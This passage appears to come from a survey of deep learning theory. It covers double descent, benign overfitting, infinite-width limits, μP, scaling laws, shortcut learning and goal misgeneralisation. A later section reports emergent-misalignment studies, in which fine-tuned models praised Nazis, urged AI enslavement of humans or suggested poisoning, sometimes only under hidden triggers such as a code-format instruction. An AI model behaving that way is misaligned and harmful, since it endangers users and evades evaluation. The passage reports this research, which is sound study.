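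Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a smaller coefficient norm. A larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so the lowest norm among those fits can be smaller. When they fitted ten points with 40 random units, the norm was about 695 and the curve was jagged. With 4,000 units, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked much smoother.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that double descent also occurs in linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the number of weights divided by the number of examples, $r^2$ the squared length of the true weights, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, and there are many weights and examples, the minimum-norm solution's squared error above the best possible is close to

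$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ if }\gamma<1,\qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ if }\gamma>1$$

The table works this out for $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$. Always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

| Weights per example, $\gamma$ | Error from fitting noise | Error from missing part of the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
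| 1.1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Near $\gamma=1$ there is little or no choice of solution, and matching the noise takes very large weights. Extra weights let the solution spread the same correction across more of them, so each can be smaller. For example, raising a prediction by 1 using a single input of value 1 takes a weight of 1. With 100 such inputs, 100 weights of 0.01 are enough, and their squared length is 0.01 instead of 1. The other source of error grows because $n$ examples determine only $n$ directions in the space of weights. If the space has $10n$ directions, the solution captures only about a tenth of the target's squared length.

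In this table the second descent never gets below the first, so double descent alone doesn't show that overparameterisation helps. Hastie and colleagues found other cases in which overparameterisation does help. If the model leaves out some relevant inputs, adding weights includes more of them, and the lowest error can lie beyond the peak. If every input is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, each new input improves the measurement, and the error can keep falling as the model grows.

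They also compared the minimum-norm solution with ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights instead of requiring an exact fit. With independent inputs of equal variance, a well-chosen penalty always did better. When some relevant inputs were missing, ridge regression performed best near $\gamma=1$, where the minimum-norm solution performs worst. The peak therefore comes from fitting the noise exactly, not from the model's size itself. In the case with hidden quantities, however, the best penalty for a large enough model was zero.

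*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues that none of this strictly contradicts the older theory, because classical analyses often measure error on fresh labels for the same inputs as in the training set. All models that fit the training data exactly make the same predictions on those inputs, so they have the same error. Double descent appears only when the inputs are new as well.

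For deep networks the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, observed the pattern in ResNets, simpler convolutional networks and transformers. They define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this number, so the test error of a single large network can fall, rise to the peak and fall again during training.

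More data can also do harm, because it moves the peak towards larger models. Some sizes of transformer translated worse after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. The effects were strongest with noisy labels. Without label noise, ResNets still had a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the pattern occurs without early stopping or regularisation, so developers who use either may never see it.

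Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the mechanism in deep networks resembles the one in linear models, but they call the question open. The mechanism may also be irrelevant to some networks. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly could take about a billion weights, which would put many image networks on the classical side of the peak. This estimate looks too high for classification, because Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer weights.

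### Where linear regression can hide noise

An error that falls again after the peak does not always become small. In the example above, it never drops below about 3.5. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm fit to noisy data is almost as accurate as the best linear rule.

The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the main directions of the data. After setting aside the $k$ strongest, one can measure how many directions effectively share the remaining variance:

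$$R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

If the remaining variance is spread equally over 100,000 directions, $R_k$ is 100,000. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, $R_k$ is 3, however many directions there are. Bartlett and colleagues proved that fitting the noise raises the error by about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

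up to constant factors. Here $k$ is the smallest number of directions one must set aside so that the total variance of the rest is at least a constant times $n$ times the largest variance among them. If that takes too large a fraction of $n$ directions, fitting the noise always does substantial damage.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones with equal variance. The fractions 10/1,000 and 1,000/100,000 are both 1%, so exact fitting adds about 2% of the noise variance, ignoring the constants. To fit an error in one label, the solution puts a tiny weight on each unimportant direction, roughly in proportion to that example's value there. A new input has unrelated values in those directions, so the contributions mostly cancel out. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) similarly describes the cost of overfitting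 as spread evenly over many directions.

The unimportant directions must also have little total variance compared with $n$ times the variance of the strongest direction. Otherwise they would absorb the real pattern along with the noise. These requirements conflict, because the variances of many nearly equal directions can easily add up to too much. For data with infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, benign interpolation requires variances that fall only just faster than $1/i$. Variances that fall as $1/i$ have an infinite sum, and those that fall as $1/i^{1.1}$ already shrink too fast. Benign interpolation is much easier to achieve in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples, where a few strong directions plus a little equal noise in all the others are enough.

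For linear regression, this is an explanatory theorem. It derives good predictions from a property of the inputs and the size of the true weights, and it identifies the data on which the method would fail. Anyone can estimate the variances without training a model. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that slowly shrinking variances in a high but finite number of dimensions may matter for deep networks too, but they leave the proof as an important open problem.

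### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network has several layers of weights, whereas linear regression has one. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network can compute only linear functions. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for how such a network learns. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each pairing a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs. A pattern's strength $s$ measures how closely the two vary together in the training data. If $u$ is how much of the pattern a network with one hidden layer has learned so far, then

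$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because $u$ is small, then accelerates, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the network has learned half the pattern after a time of

$$\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

With $u_0=0.001$, a pattern of strength 10 is half learned at $0.46\tau$, when the network has learned only 0.25% of a pattern of strength 1. The weaker pattern is half learned at $3.45\tau$. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for long periods and drops quickly in between, as it often does in ordinary networks.

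The solution assumes a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. Simulations that started from small random weights came close to this solution. A nonlinear network trained on the same task, with data generated from a branching hierarchy, behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. Simon and colleagues report later work in which smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches all strengthened the tendency to learn a few patterns at a time.

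This order of learning could help generalisation if the strong patterns are real and the weak ones are mostly noise, because stopping early would then keep the real patterns and leave out the noise. But if training continues, a network with enough hidden units eventually learns every pattern in the training data, including the noise. The theory can therefore explain why early stopping works, but it doesn't by itself explain benign interpolation.

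### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

Nonlinear networks become easier to analyse when their layers are infinitely wide, but the result depends on how one scales the output. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N^{c}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\max(w_i\cdot x,0)$$

Suppose the starting weights are random and of size about 1. The $N$ terms partly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt N$.

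With $c=1/2$, the output starts at about 1. The gradient for each weight contains a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, and each weight moves by about that much during training. Moving one unit's weights this far changes the output by about $1/\sqrt N\times1/\sqrt N=1/N$. But training moves all the units in directions that reduce the loss, so the $N$ changes add up to about 1. With 10,000 units, the network can fit its data while each weight moves by only about 0.01.

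With $c=1$, the output starts near zero and the gradients are smaller, so theorists raise the learning rate in proportion to $N$. Each weight then moves by about 1, which is as large as its starting value.

| | Output divided by $\sqrt N$ | Output divided by $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | About 1 | Close to 0 |
| Movement of each weight | About $1/\sqrt N$ | About 1 |
| What hidden units respond to | Fixed by the random starting weights | Changes to suit the data |
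| Equivalent description | Linear regression with a fixed kernel | A changing distribution of units |
| Usual names | Neural tangent kernel, or lazy, limit | Mean-field, or rich, limit |

When the weights hardly move, one can replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights $w_0$:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

This is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights. Training it with squared loss is therefore linear regression, with one feature for each weight in the network. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs in these features:

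$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0)$$

The architecture determines the kernel before training starts. The kernel determines the inductive bias, which connects these networks to the earlier results on minimum-norm solutions. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can accurately predict the average test error of such networks on any target by taking the structure of the data into account. This is a theory of generalisation, but only for networks that don't learn new features, and it tends to overestimate how many examples ordinary networks need. As Chan notes in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, ordinary small networks have outperformed their equivalent kernels.

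Bartlett's theorem doesn't apply directly even in this limit, because it assumes that the features are combinations of independent random quantities, and a network's gradients are not. Hastie and colleagues rely instead on the universality hypothesis that the error stays the same when the features are replaced with Gaussian ones that have the same correlations. They proved this for one simple nonlinear model, and later work confirmed it in other cases, but it isn't true of all data.

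In the mean-field limit, theorists track the distribution of the units' weights rather than individual units. The units can specialise, which helps on some tasks. For instance, if the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. These proofs cover particular targets and usually assume Gaussian inputs, and no general solution exists.

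Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss fell while the weights barely moved.

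Many theorists go further and regard real networks as rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model's grid approximates the atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis. It implies that finite size usually makes predictions worse and is useful only for saving data, memory and computing time. The infinite model did best in Belkin and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which fits the hypothesis. But Bartlett and colleagues found that benign interpolation is far more common in finite dimensions, and they suggest that cutting an infinite model down to a finite one might help when the model fits noise. Simon and colleagues accept that the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

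### Choosing learning rates for large networks

The analysis of infinite width has a practical use in choosing a learning rate. Trying many values on a very large network takes a lot of compute, so engineers would rather find the best value on a small one. Under the usual settings, however, the best value changes with width.

The same learning rate has a larger effect on a unit with more inputs because random starting weights and training updates add up differently. When a unit sums $N$ inputs, its random weights partly cancel, and engineers divide them by $\sqrt N$ to keep the sum's typical size steady as $N$ grows. Updates point in a common direction, so their effects reinforce one another. If a step changes each weight by the same amount, the total effect is proportional to $N$, so going from 100 inputs to 10,000 makes the same learning rate about 100 times as powerful.

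The remedy is to write each setting as a constant times a power of the width $N$, such as $\eta=\eta_0N^{c}$, and to choose the powers so that training neither stalls nor explodes as $N$ grows. Using the Tensor Programs framework, Greg Yang and colleagues showed that all such choices lead to one of two limits, in which the features either stay fixed, as with the neural tangent kernel, or keep changing. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the choice that keeps them changing, and it extends the mean-field idea to networks of any depth.

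Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 on transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. As the networks became wider, the best learning rate fell with the standard settings but stayed nearly constant with μP, so engineers could find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. Later work extended the method to networks of different depths.

The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It concerns networks of infinite width, whereas real widths are far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise at widths small enough to test. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few summary statistics stabilise quickly and approximately determine those settings. It is also unclear how widely developers use the method. When Imbue, the company where Simon works, announced Simon and colleagues' paper, it said that μP is now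 used to train production-scale language models. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan reports that deep learning engineers told him academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models, though he treats μP as a notable exception to the field's lack of applications.

A related rule is that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate of SGD, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Theorists derive this by treating SGD as an approximation to a continuous random process. This rule and μP make training easier to control, but neither explains why the trained network works on new data.

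### Sharpness and the learning rate

Other work starts from measurements. When researchers train a network by full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, usually rises and then settles near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates.

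A single weight is enough to show why this value is special. If the loss is $\frac12hw^2$, the curvature is $h$ and the gradient is $hw$, so each step gives

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta hw=(1-\eta h)\,w$$

The weight approaches zero only if $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $h<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it jumps back and forth across the minimum while getting closer. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

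In a real network, training usually continues without such an explosion because the curvature depends on the weights. Suppose the loss is $\frac12hw^2$ as before, but $h$ is now also a trainable weight. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $\frac12w^2$, so each step lowers the curvature by $\frac12\eta w^2$. While $w$ is small, this reduction is negligible. Once the oscillations have grown to $w=3$, each step lowers the curvature by 0.45, and a few steps bring it from 21 to below 20. The oscillations then shrink. Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022, using the third derivatives of the loss.

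Cohen and colleagues (2025) then divided the path of the weights into a smooth average and rapid oscillations around it. Simon and colleagues describe the average as behaving like gradient descent with infinitely small steps and an added penalty on curvature. This model closely matched the paths of realistic networks under several full-batch training methods. In this account, the learning rate affects the path by setting the form and strength of the penalty.

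The theory explains why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but there is no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. For training with small random batches, similar results exist only in special cases. The theory also doesn't explain generalisation. Even if training limits sharpness, experiments have not found that flatness guarantees good predictions in general. Simon and colleagues list the connection between curvature and generalisation among their open problems.

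### Scaling laws

Within a family of architectures, the reducible part of a large network's test loss falls approximately as a power law as developers increase the amount of data, the number of weights or the computing budget. For $n$ training examples, the power law has the form $n^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,000 times as much data.

Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations, including the dimension of the data. Suppose the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The typical distance from a new example to the nearest of $n$ training examples then shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. If the loss is proportional to the square of this distance, it falls as $n^{-2/d}$, which gives an exponent of 0.1 when $d=20$.

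Another type of explanation assumes that the task itself contains a power law. Suppose the task consists of many separate patterns, and the $i$-th most common accounts for a share of the loss proportional to $i^{-1.1}$. A model that has learned the $m$ most common patterns has a remaining loss roughly proportional to $m^{-0.1}$. If $m$ grows in proportion to the number of weights, the exponent for model size is 0.1.

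Since such different assumptions can lead to the same exponent, finding a power law is weak evidence for any of them. A stronger test would be to measure some property of the data and architecture, calculate the exponent from it, and only then train the networks. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could do this reliably across realistic settings. They mention work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) as a step in that direction. Other studies from the same year suggest that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser, so measuring the data alone may not be enough.

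The infinite-width limits also help little here if the dataset stays fixed, because an infinite network can fit all of it and no dependence on size remains. Theorists therefore study limits in which the data and the number of weights grow together.

Scaling laws are curves fitted to performance on new data, so they can predict that performance but don't explain it. The random-label experiment raises the question of why a network that can memorise its training set also predicts well, and even a successful theory of the exponents would answer a somewhat different question. The exponents describe how quickly a language model improves with more resources, and a model that sees each piece of text about once has hardly any generalisation gap to explain.

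### How much the programme explains

In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan objected that this kind of research has mostly explained phenomena that experiments had already revealed. He was also struck by how much less ambitious it is than the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests. Even a complete learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

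Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare their programme to physics and leave the study of individual mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. They also agree that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but they argue that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning can be useful before there is a theory of the whole. Besides μP and scaling laws, their examples include new optimisers and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

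Three days later, Chan changed his mind, mainly about the history. He had associated infinite width with the neural tangent kernel, which he considered beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn", and had credited μP to Yang's individual genius. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he explains that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through random networks, which helped persuade him that the field's progress had been cumulative. A commenter doubted that μP could lead to an understanding relevant to AI safety. Chan agreed that safety was probably not its main application, but said μP was still evidence against dismissing theory as having no successes.

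Chan still thinks that nothing in mean-field theory or Tensor Programs addresses the puzzles about generalisation raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. He is right about μP, which was designed to keep training stable, and the same is true of the results on sharpness. Mean-field theory comes somewhat closer, because it can show that learning features reduces the number of examples needed for certain targets. But this does not explain how a network can fit noisy labels and still predict well.

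The theorems about linear regression do address that question. They show how a model with more weights than examples can fit every label, even noisy ones, and still predict nearly optimally, and they specify which data make this possible. The neural tangent kernel extends part of this explanation to very wide networks with frozen features. Nobody has a comparable result for networks that learn their features from realistic data. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and kernel methods only in their inputs. Simon and colleagues put a solvable model that is nonlinear in both at the top of their list of open problems.

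## What theory says about behaviour on new inputs

The generalisation bounds and the theorems about linear regression both concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. A network in use also receives inputs from other sources, and a low test error, even one proved exactly, is much weaker evidence that it will perform well on those.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in all the available photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. It could learn a rule based on the animal's shape or one based on the background. Both rules have zero error on the training photographs, on held-back photographs and on the whole distribution they come from. But the background rule mistakes every cow on a beach for a camel, while the shape rule classifies them all correctly. No bound on test error can distinguish the two rules, because their test errors are the same.

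Part of a guarantee carries over if the new source $D'$ makes no input more than $M$ times as probable as the old source $D$ did. The error rate is the total probability of the inputs that a function gets wrong, so it can grow by at most the same factor:

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h)\le M\,\mathrm{err}_D(h)$$

If one photograph in a thousand shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, a rule that identifies the animal by the background has an error of 0.1%. In a new source that contains only such photographs, each is 1,000 times as probable, so $M$ is 1,000 and the bound on the error rises to 100%, which is the rule's actual error there. If the old source had no such photographs, $M$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee about the new source.

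Predicting behaviour on the beach requires knowing which rule training will produce, which theory lets us work out for linear regression. Let the shape be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, the background +10 for grass and −10 for sand, and the correct output +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest weights that fit the training data, which are 1/101 on the shape and 10/101 on the background. For a cow on sand the output is $(1-100)/101$, or about −0.98, so the model classifies it as a camel. As with the earlier switch from metres to kilometres, the result depends on the scale of the features, regardless of which feature makes an animal a cow.

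### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days $T$ that person stays infectious. Early on, case numbers grow at the rate $\beta-1/T$, so the early data determine only this difference. The values $\beta=0.3$ and $T=10$ give growth of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta=0.7$ and $T=2$. Both fit the early data, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. In the paper's simulations, the starting point of gradient descent determined the forecast.

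They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on another image collection. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

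| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on some altered images their accuracy varied more than ten times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting its accuracy on the altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

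But the random seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while the copies differ by only a few points, so they mostly share whatever makes pixelated images hard for them.

In language models the seed made a bigger difference. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had the models compare sentences about "a doctor" or another profession with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between the models' gender associations and the share of women in each profession in the US was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others, a difference not visible in their test scores.

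They also proved a result about networks with fixed, random hidden weights and trained output weights. As the numbers of inputs, units and examples grow together, any two such networks approach the same test error. But for each network there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. The calculation agreed well with simulations. However, an adversary who knows the hidden weights has to choose the shift, so we can't infer from the theorem how often natural changes do the same damage.

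### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Training also has biases that don't vary with the seed, including one toward simple functions. This bias helps when the simple function is the intended one, but does harm when the simplest feature that predicts the label is a shortcut, which works on the training data but isn't what the task is about.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to test this. Each image had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One label always went with a 0 and a car, and the other with a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to chance, although the photographs still determined the label.

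In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a medical task. They trained ResNet-50 to detect tumours in prostate tissue from either ordinary colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same tissue, which record ten wavelengths and carry more chemical information. Test accuracy was 83.9% with the stained images and 76.4% with the infrared ones, each plus or minus four or five points.

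The infrared images did contain the missing information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on those images reached 83.2% accuracy. They then removed all spatial detail, leaving each image with a single overall spectrum, and retrained. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images, so the infrared network had learned almost nothing useful about the shapes in the tissue. Oh and colleagues conclude that the network's bias towards simplicity led it to rely on a few easily learned differences in the spectrum. The test patients were new, but their images came from the same equipment, so here the bias seems to have raised even the ordinary test error.

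Shortcuts can also affect what a system appears to aim for. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

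This is goal misgeneralisation. The agents' skills carried over to the new levels, but the agents used them to reach the end rather than to get the coin. As with the cows and camels, the training rewards favoured neither goal. When the coin's position varied in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Running right is probably the simpler goal, but the experiment didn't measure simplicity.

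### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In one surprising case, training a language model on a narrow task changed its behaviour on unrelated requests. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The examples did not mark the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze.

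On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were clearly misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful. On a larger set the figure was 5.9%, and the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it.

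*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on two versions of GPT and two of Qwen, and alignment scores fell in all four. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, while correct advice in the same fields didn't produce it. They also produced it by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Because a reward is a number and carries far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

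Measuring the effect is harder than these results suggest. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that most studies use small sets of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the measured rate of bad behaviour changes with the model that grades the answers. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and gave separate scores for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

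Superficial features of the data can mislead too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a model misaligned with examples of risky financial advice, then seemed to reverse the misalignment with just 40 examples of safe advice. Further examples of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid reversal disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

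A model may also be misaligned even if its answers to standard questions show almost no sign of it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Adding an instruction to format answers as a string of Python code raised the rate to 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

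Training on recipes gave similar results. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Insecure code written for teaching purposes had not appeared to cause misalignment in the original experiments, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts. In each case, the failure occurred on a different distribution of questions from the one the standard test covered.

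### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

Training data consisting of bad financial advice fits at least two rules, "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about money". The narrow rule needs an extra condition, so a preference for simple functions might favour the broad one. When harmless conversations are mixed in, the broad rule no longer fits the data. That would explain why the models of Dubiński and colleagues learned a condition, but not why the condition was the format in one case and the sea in another.

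There is some direct evidence that the broad solution is easier. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who used measures of efficiency and stability and found that models reach general misalignment much more easily than the narrow kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by training one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but answered general questions better. The differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers, so they found no convincing example. Their failure to find one is fairly weak evidence, since all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

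Another explanation relies more on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable themes. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, that strongly controlled misalignment. They call the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

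Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. If they are right, the broad rule is easy to learn partly because the model has already learned from fiction how villains talk.

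*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested how earlier training affects the spread of misalignment from one task to others. It used artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data. The model then learned the aligned versions before training for eight steps on one misaligned task. When the misaligned behaviour was hard to learn, a larger share in pretraining increased the spread, measured relative to the change on the trained task, from about 0.20 to 0.37. The share hardly affected the spread when the behaviour was easy to learn.

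These explanations could all be partly true. Domingues and colleagues observe that the explanations make competing predictions, but that nobody can yet test them against one another because each rests on different models, data and code.

All of them came after the discovery, which Betley called "a totally accidental finding". Some later results count as predictions. The persona account implied that strengthening the right feature would misalign a model without any fine-tuning, and it did. Wang and colleagues also report that the feature sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation in scores. But these methods start from measurements of a particular model. No theory of generalisation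 predicted that fine-tuning on flawed code would have such an effect.

### A lower bound on false statements

Theory has done better with hallucination, a narrower but common failure in which language models confidently state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging whether statements are valid.

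Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. A language model gives each statement $x$ a probability $q(x)$, and its error rate $\mathrm{err}$ is the total probability of the statements in $E$. The yes-or-no test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution $p$ and half of errors picked uniformly from $E$. To take the test with a language model, accept a statement if $q(x)>1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. If the resulting answers are wrong with probability $e$, then

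$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $p$ give to the set of accepted statements.

The proof starts from the fact that $2e$ is the share of errors that the test accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the share of accepted errors is at most the total probability that the model assigns to them. The share of rejected valid statements is the probability that $p$ assigns to everything below the threshold, which exceeds the model's probability for the same statements by at most $\delta$. The model's probability below the threshold is split between rejected errors and rejected valid statements. Each of these valid statements has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$.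 The accepted and rejected errors together have probability $\mathrm{err}$ under the model, so adding the bounds gives $2e\le\mathrm{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$.

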